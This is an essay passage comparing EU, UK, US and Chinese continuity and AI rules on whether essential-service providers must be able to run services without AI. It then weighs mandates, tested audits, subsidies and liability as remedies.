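Continuity laws aim to keep a service running, so they apply whatever causes a disruption. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated organisations to assess their risks, write a resilience plan, and take measures to respond to incidents and recover from them, including business continuity measures. They must also consider staff training and exercises. Governments had until July 2026 to identify these organisations, which then have ten months to comply. An AI failure that seriously disrupts the service would count as an incident. But the Directive doesn't set a minimum service level or require organisations to test running the service without AI. It leaves cybersecurity to another law, NIS2, which also calls for backups and crisis management.

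Banks and other financial firms have stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and covers digital services broadly enough to include most AI tools from outside suppliers. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. For services that support critical or important functions, they also need a sufficiently tested plan for leaving a supplier without disrupting their business or harming clients. They must consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. But a bank can satisfy the exit rule by moving to a different AI supplier, so it may pass every test even if no one has to work without AI.

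The UK's rules for banks and insurers come closest to the principle. Each firm identifies its important business services, such as making payments, and sets an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption to that service it could tolerate. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and they must test whether they can. For example, if a bank sets a one-day limit for payments and loses the AI tool that screens them for fraud, it has to get payments moving again within a day, with either people or simpler software. This is very nearly a minimum service level with a required test. The weakness is that firms choose the scenarios themselves, so a bank that never considers losing its AI tool will not test for it.

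US health law doesn't specifically require hospitals to practice treating patients without AI tools. Under the security rule of HIPAA, the health privacy law, hospitals need an "emergency mode operation plan" for their electronic records. The plan must keep critical processes going to protect the security of those records, not to treat patients. Testing it is "addressable", which means a hospital can document why testing isn't reasonable and do something else. In January 2025, the US health department proposed requiring a test every year. Hospitals that take part in Medicare must also rehearse their emergency plans twice a year, but they can choose which emergency to rehearse, such as a flood.

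In China, the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to back up important systems, make emergency plans and hold regular drills. An amendment in force since January 2026 added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better monitoring of risks. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, addresses the ability to take over most clearly, but it isn't binding. It advises users in key sectors not to rely completely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

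American rules specifically about AI mostly don't address whether service providers can take over when it fails. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Those frameworks deal with dangerous models, not with what a hospital does if a developer withdraws one. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does cover infrastructure that AI controls, but it requires a reasonable risk management policy and leaves the details to recognised standards. One such standard, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, recommends having ways to deactivate a faulty system, making contingency plans for failures of outside suppliers' AI, and considering alternatives that don't use AI.

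| Rule | Must people be able to override or stop the AI? | Is a backup required? | Must the provider prove it can run the service without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Optional | No |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | No | Continuity measures | No |
| DORA | No | Yes | No, but it must test continuity and exit plans |
| UK impact tolerances | No | Whatever the tolerance needs | Only if it tests that scenario |
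| HIPAA security rule | No | Yes, for records | No |
| China's 2024 framework (not binding) | Yes | Yes, human or traditional methods | No |

A provider subject to several of these rules could comply with all of them and still be unable to run the service without its AI. It could have a stop button under the AI Act and a continuity plan whose only backup is another AI supplier. None of the rules requires it to count the people it would need during an AI outage or check whether they have kept their skills. Outside finance, providers rarely have to find out whether neighbouring providers depend on the same model.

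Regulators already demand stronger proof in some industries. Nuclear plants must show that every crew can perform certain manual actions in time, and grid operators must have a backup in case they lose a control centre. The joint guidance on AI from several countries' cybersecurity agencies also covers fallbacks, but it is voluntary.

### Mandates, audits, subsidies and liability

A mandate is the simplest remedy. In the invented example, a rule that makes the provider spend 1 million a year leaves society 1 million better off. A mandate also protects careful providers from competitors that save money by cutting their fallbacks. Sweden passed a similar law for cash as electronic payments replaced banknotes. Since 2021, its largest banks have had to keep offering cash services. But a provider can comply with a mandate on paper but not in practice, and a uniform rule may force some providers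 to preserve skills that no longer matter.

An audit that includes a real test deals with the first problem, while one that only reviews the written plan achieves much less. Suppose an untested fallback works half the time, and regular testing raises that to 90 per cent because staff find and fix the faults. Society's expected saving rises from 1 million to 1.8 million a year, so the tests are worth paying for if they cost less than 0.8 million a year. The 90 per cent is a guess, and drills can harm people who use the service.

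The provider loses 0.6 million a year by keeping the fallback, so a subsidy slightly larger than that would persuade it to keep it. If a regulator controls prices, it could instead let the provider recover the full 1 million from customers, or 2 a year from each of 500,000 households. Without a test, though, the regulator may be paying for a fallback that the provider lists in its accounts but doesn't have. Governments also tend to cut such payments, as providers cut fallbacks, because nothing visible happens when they do.

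Liability would make the provider pay for the harm an outage causes others. If it had to pay the whole 100 million, its expected yearly loss would be 2 million, and it would have good reason to keep the fallback. But a company with assets of only 30 million can't lose more than that, so its expected yearly loss is at most 0.6 million, and cutting the fallback still saves money. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers required drills.

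Liability can also discourage people from stopping a faulty tool. A provider that has to compensate customers for every outage, but can blame the supplier for wrong output, will hesitate to switch the tool off. The EU's new product liability rules make suppliers of defective software, including AI, liable for injuries and damage to private property, but they don't make a service provider liable for having no fallback. The rules apply to products sold from December 2026.

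For most essential services, the best choice looks like a legal requirement that providers stay able to take over from the AI, checked by a realistic test and funded through regulated prices or public budgets. The regulator should set the minimum service level and require at least one test in which the AI is unavailable and no other AI model replaces it. Liability can then deter providers from cheating on the test.

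Small providers would find the rule hardest to meet. A village water supplier with four employees, for example, might need to double its staff. Several small suppliers that use different AI tools could cut their costs by sharing a reserve team and practising together.
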